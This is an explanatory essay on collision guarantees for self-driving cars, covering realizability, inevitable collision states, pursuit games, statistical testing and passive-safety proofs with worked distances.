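# Why no self-driving car can be guaranteed against every collision, and how assume-guarantee specifications respond

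## What would a guarantee against collisions have to say?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates instead of a person. Safety is a large part of the case for building one. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, cites a World Health Organization figure of over 1.2 million road deaths a year and attributes most crashes to drivers' inattention and errors. The argument is that replacing the driver should prevent most crashes, and it easily leads people to ask for a guarantee that the car will never collide with anything.

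A collision between two cars involves two drivers, and the manufacturer of a self-driving car designs only one of them. A guarantee against collisions is therefore partly a claim about how other drivers will behave, and it must be worded precisely before anyone can judge whether a car could meet it.

### The controller and everything else

The controller is the part of the car that chooses steering, braking and acceleration from what it has observed. The environment is everything the controller does not choose, including the road, the weather and, most importantly, the motion of other road users. Other drivers may react to the car, for example by giving way or panicking, but the controller does not choose their speed or steering.

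A state is the position and speed of the car and of everyone near it at one moment. Which states can come next depends on what the others do and on the limits of the car's own tyres and brakes. Fraichard uses a toy example to show how such limits can create a deadline. A robot stands in a trash compactor while a plate closes in on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the plate is 10 metres away and moves at 1 metre a second, so it arrives in 10 seconds. The nearest exit is 6 metres to the side and the robot's top speed is 2 metres a second, so escape takes 3 seconds. The robot therefore has less than 7 seconds to start moving towards the exit. After that, a collision is unavoidable, even though the plate has not yet reached the robot.

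A strategy is a rule that assigns one controller action to every possible history of observations. *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, by Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia, defines it as a function from finite sequences of inputs to an output. Because the sequences are finite, the rule can use the whole past but must produce the next action before the rest of the input arrives.

Fraichard lists hardware failures, software bugs and perceptual errors among the causes of collisions, but sets them aside to study a fourth cause, wrong decisions by a car that works properly and understands its surroundings. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe driving from the company Mobileye. It makes a similar distinction between functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software,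 and nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when nothing is faulty.

From here on, we still assume that perception and hardware work. Any remaining limit then comes from other drivers alone, and it also applies to real cars, because worse sensors cannot remove it. A guarantee proved for a car with perfect perception, however, holds for a real car only to the extent that its sensors and brakes meet the proof's assumptions.

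### One rule for every driver

With these pieces in place, the guarantee has this form:

*There is a strategy f such that, for every behaviour e of the environment, the run that f and e produce together contains no collision.*

In symbols, the guarantee is ∃f ∀e: no collision in run(f, e), where f is the car's strategy and e is the behaviour of everything around it. A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it for every e. Reversing the quantifiers gives the much weaker claim that for every e, some sequence of actions would have avoided a collision. A crash investigator can often establish this, because the investigator knows how the other driver moved and can point to the manoeuvre that would have worked. The controller has to choose its manoeuvre without knowing how the other driver will move.

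Suppose a van is moving slowly down a two-lane, one-way street, straddling the line between the lanes. A self-driving car coming up behind will reach the van in one second and is going too fast to stop in time. The van's driver is about to pull into either the left or the right lane, leaving the other free. Steering into the free lane takes the car a full second, so it has to start now, before it is clear which lane that will be.

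To avoid a collision, the car should go right if the van goes left, and left if the van goes right. But when it has to choose, the controller has seen exactly the same things in both cases, so its strategy gives the same action in both, and one of the van's two moves causes a collision. A controller that tossed a coin would avoid a collision only about half the time, so it couldn't provide a guarantee either.

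The outcome changes if the scenario starts half a second earlier, with the van a second and a half away, and the van's driver starts to pull over within that extra half second. The controller can then wait, detect which lane is coming free and steer into it. The car and the van are the same as before, but a winning strategy now exists because the longer gap gives the controller more information before it must steer.

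Kupferman and colleagues give an abstract version of the problem. A system controls one on-off signal, its environment controls another, and the specification requires the two to match at all times. Any sequence the environment might produce has a matching sequence, which is simply a copy of it. Yet no strategy works, because the system has to set its signal first and the environment can then do the opposite. They call a specification universally satisfiable if, as here, every environment sequence has a system sequence that satisfies it. Every realizable specification has this property, but so do many unrealizable ones. The two properties would be equivalent if the system could see the whole future before acting, and a limited look-ahead is sometimes enough to make a specification realizable, as the half second was for the car.

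Plain satisfiability is a still weaker property. It requires only one behaviour of the environment and one sequence of the car's actions that together satisfy the specification. A recording of one drive across town without a breach establishes only this property.

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) defines a specification as unrealizable if every strategy fails on some sequence of inputs. The sequence can differ from one strategy to the next, which makes a guarantee easier to refute than if a single manoeuvre had to defeat every possible controller. For example, the van can defeat a controller that goes left by turning left, and one that goes right by turning right.

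Researchers often describe this as a game. In *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018), the controller plays against an opponent who knows its strategy and always makes the worst possible move. The opponent is meant to cover every possible behaviour, not to model ordinary motorists. A controller that can handle the worst behaviour can also handle a careless, drunk or merely unlucky driver.

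### Never crashing, and still arriving

"No collision" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so the two requirements are written □(no collision) and ◇(arrived).

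They fail in different ways. A breach of a safety property happens at a definite moment, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo it. A breach of a liveness property has no such moment, because a car that has not arrived by Friday may still arrive on Saturday. Only an endless run without arrival breaks the promise. (Add a deadline and "arrives" becomes a safety property, since there is now a moment at which the car has failed.)

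A car that never leaves the garage meets the first demand and fails the second. The software newsletter Computer Things makes the general point that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties but never does anything good. A car parked at the kerb also does nothing, however, and a passing lorry can still hit it. The garaged car avoids this because the walls keep the environment out. Standing still prevents a car from driving into anything, but does little to prevent others from driving into it.

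So a useful guarantee must cover both collision avoidance and progress, and the same strategy must achieve both. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) gave several proofs that a robot avoids certain kinds of collision. They also proved that under stated conditions the same cautious robot can still reach a goal and get through an intersection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly require a model of careful driving to be useful, meaning that it does not make the car so defensive that it confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

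### Unconditional, conditional and statistical claims

The strongest guarantee is absolute safety, which means that no collision can follow, whatever the environment does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a single action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. Fraichard defines absolute safety for the car as a whole, as the assurance that no collision will ever take place, whatever happens around it. A manufacturer that could prove such a claim would not need to make exceptions for how other drivers behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and Fraichard all conclude that a car in real traffic cannot be absolutely safe, and the proof is short.

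A conditional claim covers only the behaviours of the environment that satisfy a stated assumption. It is true if a single strategy avoids collisions for all of them. Mitsch and colleagues, for instance, let obstacles move in any way, provided that they stay below a known top speed. Their proofs cover all of the model's infinitely many runs, which no programme of test drives could do. As they acknowledge, such proofs cannot establish whether the model is realistic. If an obstacle exceeds the speed bound, the theorem is still true but no longer applies.

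Conditional claims therefore vary greatly in worth, depending on what they assume. Fraichard describes planners that predict one future path for each moving obstacle and avoid all of those paths. The resulting guarantee is valid for the predicted future, but any discrepancy between that future and the actual one voids it. Assuming that every driver will follow one particular path is a much stronger assumption than a bound on speed. The proof doesn't establish how often an assumption holds on a given road, which has to be determined by observation.

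A statistical claim states a rate, such as deaths per hour of driving, rather than ruling out every collision. The evidence for it is miles driven, which has one advantage over proof because it comes from actual sensors, brakes and drivers instead of a model of them. But this evidence covers only behaviour that occurred during the test, in roughly the proportions in which it occurred, and a mile on an empty road counts as much as a mile in heavy traffic.

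Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated in 2017 how much driving a strong statistical claim would need. They start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. That gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure they borrow from airbags and aviation standards. Gathering evidence about an event that rare takes something like 10⁹ hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Showing that the car is as good as a human driver would take about 30 million miles.

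Even 30 billion miles would leave a lot of doubt. If a car's true rate is p fatal accidents per hour and it drives for 1/p hours, the chance that it finishes with a clean record is (1 − p)^(1/p), or about 37 per cent for small p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a looser bound, at least e⁻² or roughly 14 per cent, which is enough to show that a car with an unacceptable rate can easily finish the test with the same record as a car that never crashes. Reducing the chance of such a false pass to 5 per cent takes about three times the distance, or some 90 billion miles without a death.

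The factor of a thousand in the estimate is Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own judgement of what people will accept, and the required mileage scales directly with it. Testers can also get by with far fewer miles if they count more common events, such as minor crashes, or disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over because the car is about to do something dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the link between "almost an accident" and an accident probably breaks down in the rare, difficult cases, which matter most for deaths. That is a fair warning about disengagements, but it applies less to counts of actual crashes.

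Their harshest claim is that changing one line of the planning software resets the count of test miles to zero. The argument for this is better than it sounds, because other drivers react to what the car does. Suppose a new version of the controller very occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses the humans around it. The old record doesn't show how they would respond, because the old version never made that movement. A simulator that perfectly reproduced the old version's accident rate could miss it too. In a later short article, Fraichard described the industry's practice as testing on the road and patching the system whenever a problem occurred, so on a strict reading each patch would discard the miles before it. That is probably too strict, since a change to the way a car parks hardly cancels what it has shown on motorways. But somebody then has to argue that the old miles still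 count, and that argument has to rest on an analysis of what changed in the software, not on the mileage.

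## Why can no controller rule out every collision?

A single situation in ordinary traffic from which every strategy leads to a collision is enough to refute a claim of absolute safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane road. The central car cannot escape, and nothing it does can ensure that its neighbours won't crash into it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on all sides, when a distracted truck driver comes up from behind. Even a car that knows everything about its surroundings and reacts almost instantly cannot avoid some kind of collision there.

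### The boxed-in car

For example, suppose the self-driving car is standing still, with one car 2 metres in front of it and another close on each side. These three cars stay where they are. A fourth car is 40 metres behind, approaching at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), and its driver does not brake.

If the boxed-in car doesn't move, the car behind hits it after 2 seconds. It can move forward at most 2 metres before hitting the car in front, which delays the impact from behind by a tenth of a second. Reversing makes that impact happen sooner, and steering left or right takes the car into one of its neighbours. Whatever the controller does, the car collides with something within 2.1 seconds. This result doesn't depend on the car's reaction time, sensors or engine power, so improving them would not change it.

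The boxed-in car is a stronger counterexample than the van straddling two lanes, because one fixed behaviour e of the environment causes a collision whatever strategy f the car uses. In symbols, ∃e ∀f: collision in run(f, e). The car behind the van could have avoided its collision by knowing the future, but once the box has closed, no manoeuvre would work even with that knowledge.

The collision can also be unavoidable when all the cars are moving. If the boxed-in car and its neighbours are travelling at 10 metres a second and the car behind is doing 30, the gap closes just as fast and the same moves fail.

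Goodall points out that, for the foreseeable future, automated cars will have to share the road with human drivers, whose errors contribute to a large share of crashes. This is awkward for supporters of automation, who often cite those crashes in its favor.

### Carelessness and malice

The calculation does not depend on why the driver behind fails to brake. A driver who is reading a phone, one who has fainted and one who wants to ram the car can all follow the same path at the same speed, and would then hit the car at the same moment. A guarantee that made an exception only for deliberate attacks would therefore still fail, because carelessness can produce the same motion.

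Mitsch and colleagues observe that avoiding every collision usually requires other vehicles to behave sensibly. They give the example of a vehicle that actively tries to run into a robot that has stopped in a corner. An inattentive driver could also hit the robot, since it can't get out of the way.

Malice matters when the self-driving car has room to move out of the way. A careless driver doesn't react to the car, so the car can escape danger by leaving that driver's path, whereas a malicious driver turns to follow it. The formal guarantee already covers malicious drivers, because "every behaviour e" includes any path a pursuer might end up driving. But working out whether the car can escape a malicious driver is much harder, because each side's best move depends on the other's.

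### Pursuit on open ground

Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, posed a famous problem of this kind in 1951. In the homicidal chauffeur problem, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian on an unbounded plane. The car is faster but cannot turn in a circle of radius less than R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Each always knows where the other is. The driver wins if the distance between them ever falls to some small length ℓ. Otherwise, the pedestrian wins. The state of the game is the pedestrian's position relative to the car's position and heading, so two numbers describe it.

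Let γ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. The driver can force a hit from every starting position if

ℓ/R > √(1 − γ²) + γ arcsin γ − 1.

If ℓ/R is smaller than the right-hand side, the driver can still hit a pedestrian who starts in a limited region in front of the car. A pedestrian who starts elsewhere can escape forever by letting the car come close and then stepping sideways, inside its turning circle. The car overshoots, and the pedestrian can repeat the sidestep each time it comes back.

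Suppose the pedestrian runs at 5 metres a second and the car drives at 10. Then γ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is about 0.13. If the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the tightest circle at that speed has a radius of 10²/8 = 12.5 metres, so ℓ would have to exceed 1.6 metres for the car to catch the pedestrian. Half the width of a car plus half the width of a person is little more than 1 metre, so the pedestrian can keep dodging. This is a rough estimate, because the model treats the car as a disc and assumes the runner never tires, but a faster vehicle clearly doesn't always catch a slower target.

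A self-driving car can't sidestep, so Isaacs's game of two cars is closer to the problem on the road. Both vehicles have a fixed speed and a minimum turning radius, and the state needs a third number for the angle between their headings. On open ground, the pursuer can force a collision from any starting position if it is faster and can corner at least as hard, as measured by speed squared divided by minimum turning radius. A pursuer that is no faster cannot catch a car that already has a lead and drives directly away from it. A faster pursuer that can't corner as hard may overshoot, as the chauffeur does, when the other car turns more tightly.

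On an empty airfield, then, an agile car with a good controller could sometimes evade a lone attacker indefinitely. A collision is certain only if the attacker outperforms the car or has helpers, or if something confines the car. In traffic, kerbs, barriers and other vehicles routinely confine cars without anyone planning it, which is why the driver behind the boxed-in car needs neither skill nor intent to hit it.

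### Inevitable collision states

In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), Fraichard and Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for the boxed-in car's situation. From such a state, the car eventually collides with something, whatever trajectory it follows. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007), Fraichard defines a state s as an inevitable collision state if and only if, for every sequence of controls φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision state. Here φ(s, t) is the state the car reaches at time t if it starts from s and applies the controls φ.

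The definition places no limit on t. A planner that checks only the next five seconds can choose a path that is clear for that time but makes a collision in the sixth second unavoidable. Fraichard found this flaw in a well-known method that accounted for the speeds of moving objects but, in practice, ignored collisions beyond a chosen time.

LaValle's simplest example is a vehicle moving along a line towards a fixed object. At speed v and with maximum braking a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres a second and 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres, so at any smaller distance a crash is already certain. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* shows that this region grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 metres a second the distance would be 100 metres. LaValle also distinguishes inevitable collision from merely being trapped. A car that cannot reverse out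 of a dead-end alley is stuck, but it can still stop and stay unharmed. The boxed-in car is also merely trapped, until someone approaches from behind without braking and a collision becomes inevitable.

Obstacles can also be more dangerous together than separately. The boxed-in car could stay where it was if it had only stationary neighbours, or pull out of the way if there were only the approaching car, but with both present it cannot avoid a collision. Fraichard makes the same point by adding a second moving plate to his trash compactor. The robot can reach a state where it still has time to dodge the first plate, but only by a route that makes hitting the second unavoidable. A controller that checks obstacles one at a time would wrongly classify that state as safe.

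The definition so far assumes that the future motion of everything else is known. On a road it isn't, so the controller needs a strategy that avoids a collision under every behaviour it has to allow for. The states from which it has such a strategy form the winning region. Allowing for more behaviours can shrink this region but never enlarge it, because a strategy must still work against all the old behaviours as well as the new ones.

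The table shows this for a car travelling at 20 metres per second in a single lane, behind a vehicle moving at the same speed. The car reacts instantly and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The gaps of 25 and 56 metres come from Fraichard's formulas.

| What the vehicle ahead may do | Gap the car needs to be sure of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Keep its speed, or brake no harder than the car can | Any gap |
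| Stop dead | 25 metres |
| Come towards the car at up to 10 metres a second | About 56 metres |
| Come towards the car faster than the car can reverse | No gap is enough |

For an object approaching at speed v_b, the required distance is (v + v_b)²/2a. This is larger than for a fixed object because the car has to stop and then reverse until it is backing away as fast as the object is approaching. A guarantee that allowed for oncoming vehicles in the lane would require the car to keep backing away indefinitely, which few people would consider sensible on a motorway.

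Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, describe how engineers compute such regions. Reachability analysis finds the states a system can get into, or the earlier states that lead to a given outcome. If the outcome is a crash, engineers can look for the earlier states from which some control leads there, or for those from which every control does. A collision is inevitable only from states in the second set. Where other vehicles matter, Zhao and colleagues include those vehicles' decisions as an "adversarial input". The car doesn't choose this input, so a guarantee has to allow for its worst value.

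Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, considers a planner that allows for every possible motion of the people around a robot. The region each person might occupy keeps growing until it covers the whole environment. Fraichard concludes that every state of the robot is then an inevitable collision state, and that a planner requiring a path guaranteed to be collision-free will never find one.

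This is correct for a planner that has to choose its whole path in advance, but it doesn't follow for a controller that can react. Overlapping regions show only that, for each path the robot might commit to, a person could move in a way that causes a collision. The homicidal chauffeur game is a counterexample to any stronger conclusion. After a minute, the car could be at any of the places the pedestrian could have reached, yet it never catches an agile pedestrian, because it can be in only one of those places at a time and the pedestrian can see which one. Proving capture requires showing that the pursuer can counter every reaction. However, a robot is safe if it can stay outside every region that others can reach.

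Several papers on robot navigation state the limit in general terms. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) states that nobody can guarantee a viable path without making assumptions about the obstacles. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi call absolute safety impossible for a robot with a limited view of an unknown, changing environment. They settle for passive safety, which means the robot is at rest if a collision happens. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* makes a more cautious claim, that permanent safety among moving objects is not possible in general, though its method achieves it in two special cases. That wording fits the pursuit games better, because moving obstacles don't make a collision unavoidable in every environment. For cars in traffic,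 the boxed-in example shows that no controller can rule out every collision.

### Could a car stay out of the box?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that good design cannot keep a car out of such a position, because every highway with more than two lanes will lead to it, and forbidding it would mean staying in the parking lot. If anything, this understates the problem, since a car in a single-lane queue between two barriers is just as confined.

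Leaving more room in front doesn't guarantee that the standing car can avoid a collision. Suppose the road ahead of it were empty, and it accelerated at 3 metres per second squared as soon as the other car was 40 metres behind. The other car would still hit it after about two and a half seconds, 9 metres further on. To escape in a straight line, the standing car would have to start accelerating while the other was still about 67 metres behind. Extra room is more useful if it lets the car steer into a free lane, but that lane has to stay free.

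The controller can't ensure that the space around the car stays open. If it leaves 20 metres in front at a red light, another driver can pull into the gap, and others can stop on both sides. Following a rule never to be boxed in therefore depends partly on other drivers, and no controller on a public road can guarantee it whatever they do. It can reduce the time the car spends boxed in, for example by dropping back instead of driving alongside a lorry, which makes a collision less likely but still possible.

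Cars spend much of their time in positions where somebody could hit them, and usually nobody does. Similarly, in 2007 Fraichard reviewed robots that had guided visitors around museums and an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station. All of them had gaps in their collision avoidance, and some treated a walking person as a stationary object, yet they had operated in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because people kept out of the way, and that among blind people the robots could have hit someone. He called the idea provocative and offered no experiment to support it. The idea is still plausible, and the boxed-in car depends on others in the same way, because it is safe at the lights as long as the drivers behind it watch the road.

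### What counts as unavoidable?

Some collisions are unavoidable, but that doesn't show that any particular crash was. Almost every crash is unavoidable in its last hundredth of a second, so the answer depends on the moment from which the crash is judged. An investigator has to choose that moment and show that, given how other road users moved afterwards, no available control would have prevented the collision. Even then, the car may have reached that state because of something it did earlier, such as following too closely.

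The car also has to judge, as it drives, whether a collision can still be avoided. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 German law that sets priorities for when harm is unavoidable, and they argue that applying it requires a formal test of whether the harm could be avoided. They say the test must prevent two errors. If the car decides too early that a collision is unavoidable, it starts preparing for an impact that it could still have avoided. Deciding too late loses time in which it could have made the impact less severe.

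Even when a collision is unavoidable, the choice of manoeuvre can matter a great deal. In an example that Goodall adapts from Marcus, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, which Goodall expects to cause a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swerves back but probably ends in a severe one. Goodall suggests that, as a first approximation, the car could compare manoeuvres by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He considers assigning the severities the hardest part morally, because injury, death and property damage have no obvious common scale.

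Even the boxed-in car may benefit from moving. The proof uses a driver who never brakes, but the controller cannot predict whether the driver will brake. Suppose the driver looks up 24 metres from the boxed-in car's original position and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in 25 metres. If the boxed-in car has stayed where it was, the other car hits it at 4 metres per second. If it has already crept forward by 2 metres, the other car stops a metre short. But if the driver never brakes, the impact can push the car that crept forward straight into the one in front. Whether creeping forward is the better choice depends on how likely the driver is to look up in time.

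## What can a car promise when others move almost arbitrarily?

A guarantee can cover a car's own part in a collision, for example that it will already have stopped, but it cannot ensure that nobody will hit the car. Mitsch and colleagues proved four guarantees of this kind for wheeled robots that drive forwards along curves. They informally aim for a robot that is never to blame for a collision, so each guarantee also determines who is to blame for the collisions it leaves possible.

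| Guarantee | What the robot promises | Assumption about obstacles | Who is to blame for remaining collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches a stationary obstacle | They never move | None remain; the robot would be to blame for any |
| Passive safety | It never touches any obstacle while it is moving | They stay below a known top speed | Whoever runs into the stopped robot |
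| Passive friendly safety | Passive safety, and it leaves obstacles enough room to stop | Also a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time | Whoever had room to stop and didn't |
| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety towards obstacles it could see when it chose its path, and it can stop within the area it could see | The same known top speed | Also whoever hits the robot from outside its view |

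"Blame" here depends on how the guarantee divides the duties, and a court might divide them differently. Static safety is enough for a car among walls, trees and parked vehicles, but its assumption fails if even one other car is moving. Passive safety, which Mitsch and colleagues take from earlier work by Maček and colleagues, is more useful in traffic. If everyone kept to it, nobody would collide, because every collision involves at least one moving party, and that party would have broken the promise.

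### The passive-safety distance

To be passively safe, a car must keep far enough from every obstacle to stop before any of them can reach it. Let v be the car's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and V the obstacles' top speed. The controller updates its commands at least every ε seconds. In the worst case, the car starts to accelerate just as an obstacle turns towards it at full speed.

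The car then accelerates for ε seconds before the controller can change its mind. It covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes (v + Aε)/b seconds and a further (v + Aε)²/2b of road. During all this time the obstacle drives straight at the car, covering V(ε + (v + Aε)/b). Adding the three distances and rearranging gives the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use:

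gap > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Here v²/2b is the braking distance from the car's current speed, and Vv/b is how far the obstacle travels while the car brakes from that speed. The remaining term accounts for the delay before braking and the speed the car gains during that delay.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and make a decision every 0.1 seconds. The obstacles around it can move at up to V = 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour). In the first 0.1 seconds, the car travels 1.01 metres and speeds up to 10.2 metres a second. It then takes another 1.7 seconds and 8.67 metres to stop. An obstacle can cover 27 metres in those 1.8 seconds, so the car needs a gap of about 36.7 metres. If the obstacles stand still, V is 0 and the gap falls to 9.7 metres, which is the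 distance for static safety.

Passive safety is a weaker requirement than avoiding the obstacle altogether. The car that needed a gap of about 56 metres to stop and then reverse away from an oncoming vehicle needs 50 metres for passive safety, because it only has to stop. The required gap also stays finite when the other vehicle is faster than the car can reverse.

In this model, obstacles can turn on the spot, jump from a standstill to top speed, and change course between the controller's decisions. Their movement is only almost arbitrary because they must move continuously and stay below the speed V, and the guarantee depends on that speed bound. Whatever gap the car keeps, a fast enough obstacle can cross it before the car has stopped. In the example, every extra metre per second of obstacle speed adds 1.8 metres to the required gap. A motorcyclist approaching at 25 metres a second would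 require nearly 55 metres, so a car that had allowed for 15 metres a second and kept a gap of 36.7 metres could still be moving when the motorcycle hit it.

In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a delivery robot. They used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for violations. The robot stops in time if the top speed it assumes is at least as high as the real one; otherwise it brakes too late.

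### Proving it for every run

The calculation above covers a car and an obstacle heading straight for each other. A proof must also cover curved paths and every sequence of decisions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore model the robot and its surroundings as a hybrid program, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. In each pass through the program's loop, the obstacle picks any velocity up to V. The controller can then brake, stay put if it has already stopped, or, if the gap is large enough, pick a new curve and accelerate. The robot and obstacle then move for up to ε seconds according to differential equations. The program doesn't specify which permitted action the controller takes, so one proof covers a family of controllers.

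The guarantees are written in differential dynamic logic, a notation for claims about programs. [α]G means that G holds after every run of the program α, while ⟨α⟩G means that it holds after at least one. Passive safety means that if the robot starts at rest, then [α](v ≠ 0 → gap > 0) holds, so whenever the robot is moving, there is still a gap between it and any obstacle.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no pass through the loop can make false. For passive safety the invariant is

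v ≠ 0 → gap > v²/2b + Vv/b.

In words, a moving car always has room to stop, even with an obstacle coming straight at it. Each of the controller's options preserves this condition:

- If the car brakes, the required distance shrinks at a rate of v + V, and the gap can't close faster than that.
- If the car stays stopped, the condition requires nothing.
- If the car accelerates, it has already checked that enough room will remain at the end of the cycle.

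Mitsch and colleagues carried out the proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera, which handled about 85 per cent of the steps automatically, but they had to supply the invariants themselves. The proofs keep A, b, ε and V as symbols, so they hold for any values an engineer chooses. To simplify the arithmetic, the basic version measures the gap along one axis at a time, which can require up to 41 per cent more room than necessary when the obstacle is diagonal from the car.

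They also proved versions for imperfect sensors and brakes. If the robot may misjudge its own position by up to a metre, the gap grows by a metre. Weaker braking can add much more. If a slippery road could halve the car's braking, the 36.7-metre gap in the example grows to about 71 metres.

In the liveness proof for intersections, the robot has to get through without hitting a vehicle that crosses its path. Safety already requires a limit on how fast the other vehicle can go. The liveness proof also assumes that it never drops below some minimum speed, because a vehicle that parked in the intersection would block the robot forever.

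The basic intersection theorem has the form ⟨α⟩G, so it shows only that some sequence of permitted choices gets the robot across. A particular controller might not make those choices. Mitsch and colleagues prove a stronger result for a robot driving to a point on an empty, straight lane, where every run arrives before a deadline with the right controller. None of the liveness theorems covers a road full of traffic.

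### Stopping in the wrong place

A car can satisfy passive safety by stopping wherever it is. Mitsch and colleagues themselves object that a robot may stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes to a halt in a motorway lane when a lorry is 80 metres behind it, travelling at 25 metres a second. The lorry's driver takes a second to react and can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The lorry needs 103 metres to stop, so it hits the car at about 14 metres a second unless the driver can steer around it. The car has put the lorry into an inevitable collision state but has still kept its promise, because it was standing still when the lorry hit it.

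Mitsch and colleagues argue that a stopped robot at least keeps the impact small. This is right for head-on collisions. If a car doing 10 metres a second stops before an oncoming car doing 15 hits it, the closing speed falls from 25 to 15. But when two vehicles travel in the same direction at the same speed, the closing speed is zero until one brakes, so stopping makes a rear-end collision more likely and more severe.

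Such stops would be common because the model allows a car in the next lane to turn at any moment and drive straight at the self-driving car, which makes the required gap large. With the same brakes and reaction cycle as before, a self-driving car travelling at 25 metres a second among others that can reach the same speed needs a gap of about 163 metres in every direction. With another car 20 metres away, it could go no faster than 3.6 metres a second, or 13 kilometres an hour. On an ordinary motorway, a self-driving car that followed this rule would have to drive very slowly or stop in its lane.

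Passive friendly safety covers the lorry case by requiring the car to leave others room to stop. If b_o is the weakest braking an obstacle may have and τ is its longest reaction time, the car must come to rest more than V²/2b_o + τV from it. For the lorry, this is the same 103 metres, so stopping with the lorry only 80 metres behind would break the guarantee. To ensure that much room, the controller has to increase its own gap by 103 metres, from 163 metres to 266.

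The stronger promise also assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the other vehicle, and both are harder to justify than a top speed. A lorry's braking depends on its load, its tyres and the road surface, and its driver's reaction time depends on whether the driver is watching. If the driver looks at a phone and takes three seconds to react instead of one, the lorry needs another 50 metres. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only that the other driver can stop in time. If the driver doesn't, Mitsch and colleagues blame the driver and count the robot as safe.

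For the friendly guarantee, Mitsch and colleagues also had to model obstacles as needing time to slow down. Assuming that obstacles can change speed instantly is cautious when the question is whether the robot can stop before they reach it. But an obstacle that can stop instantly would never need the robot to leave it room to stop.

Passive friendly safety answers the objection in principle, but it makes motorway driving even less practical. The car can drop back from the vehicle in front, but it can't control how closely the driver behind follows. If that driver comes too close, the controller's only guaranteed response is to brake.

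Passive orientation safety relaxes this requirement. Under ordinary passive safety, a vehicle close behind can force the robot to stop even when the robot's path leads away from it. Under passive orientation safety, the robot must keep its distance only from obstacles it could see when it chose its current curve, but it must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see then. Mitsch and colleagues consider this suitable for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what it can see.

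This rule lets a car with a forward view keep driving when somebody is close behind, but it doesn't protect the lorry and only makes the lorry's driver responsible for the collision. Two robots driving side by side, each with a narrow view to the front, could both keep the promise and still collide when their paths cross. The rule also doesn't shorten the gap the car must keep to vehicles in front, because they may still turn round and drive at it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety shortens that gap by assuming a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake.

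### Runtime safety layers

A self-driving car's main software usually relies on machine learning, which is much harder to verify than the simple controllers above. Some engineers therefore add a runtime safety layer, a small verified component that checks what the main software is about to do and overrides it if necessary. The idea goes back to Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. Three designs from 2026 still differ considerably in what they assume about obstacles.

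*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that protects against obstacles the learned software has missed. The layer has its own simple detector, which uses laser measurements and provably finds any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned software overlooks something in the car's lane, the layer brakes. The guarantee assumes that all obstacles are static, so it is a form of static safety, although it also protects against one kind of perception failure, which the argument so far has set aside.

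Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds if an obstacle moves away from the car, since this only gives the car more room to stop. They conclude that it applies to highways where oncoming traffic is physically separated. That seems too broad, because another car can cut in from the next lane at less than the stopping distance. They describe crossing and adversarial road users as an open problem, and they ran their main tests in a simulator with a parked obstacle and no other traffic. In 2016, Aniculaesei and colleagues described an earlier Simplex design for robots that also guaranteed safety only among stationary obstacles. Its designers said they could extend it to passive safety if they knew a bound on the obstacles' speed.

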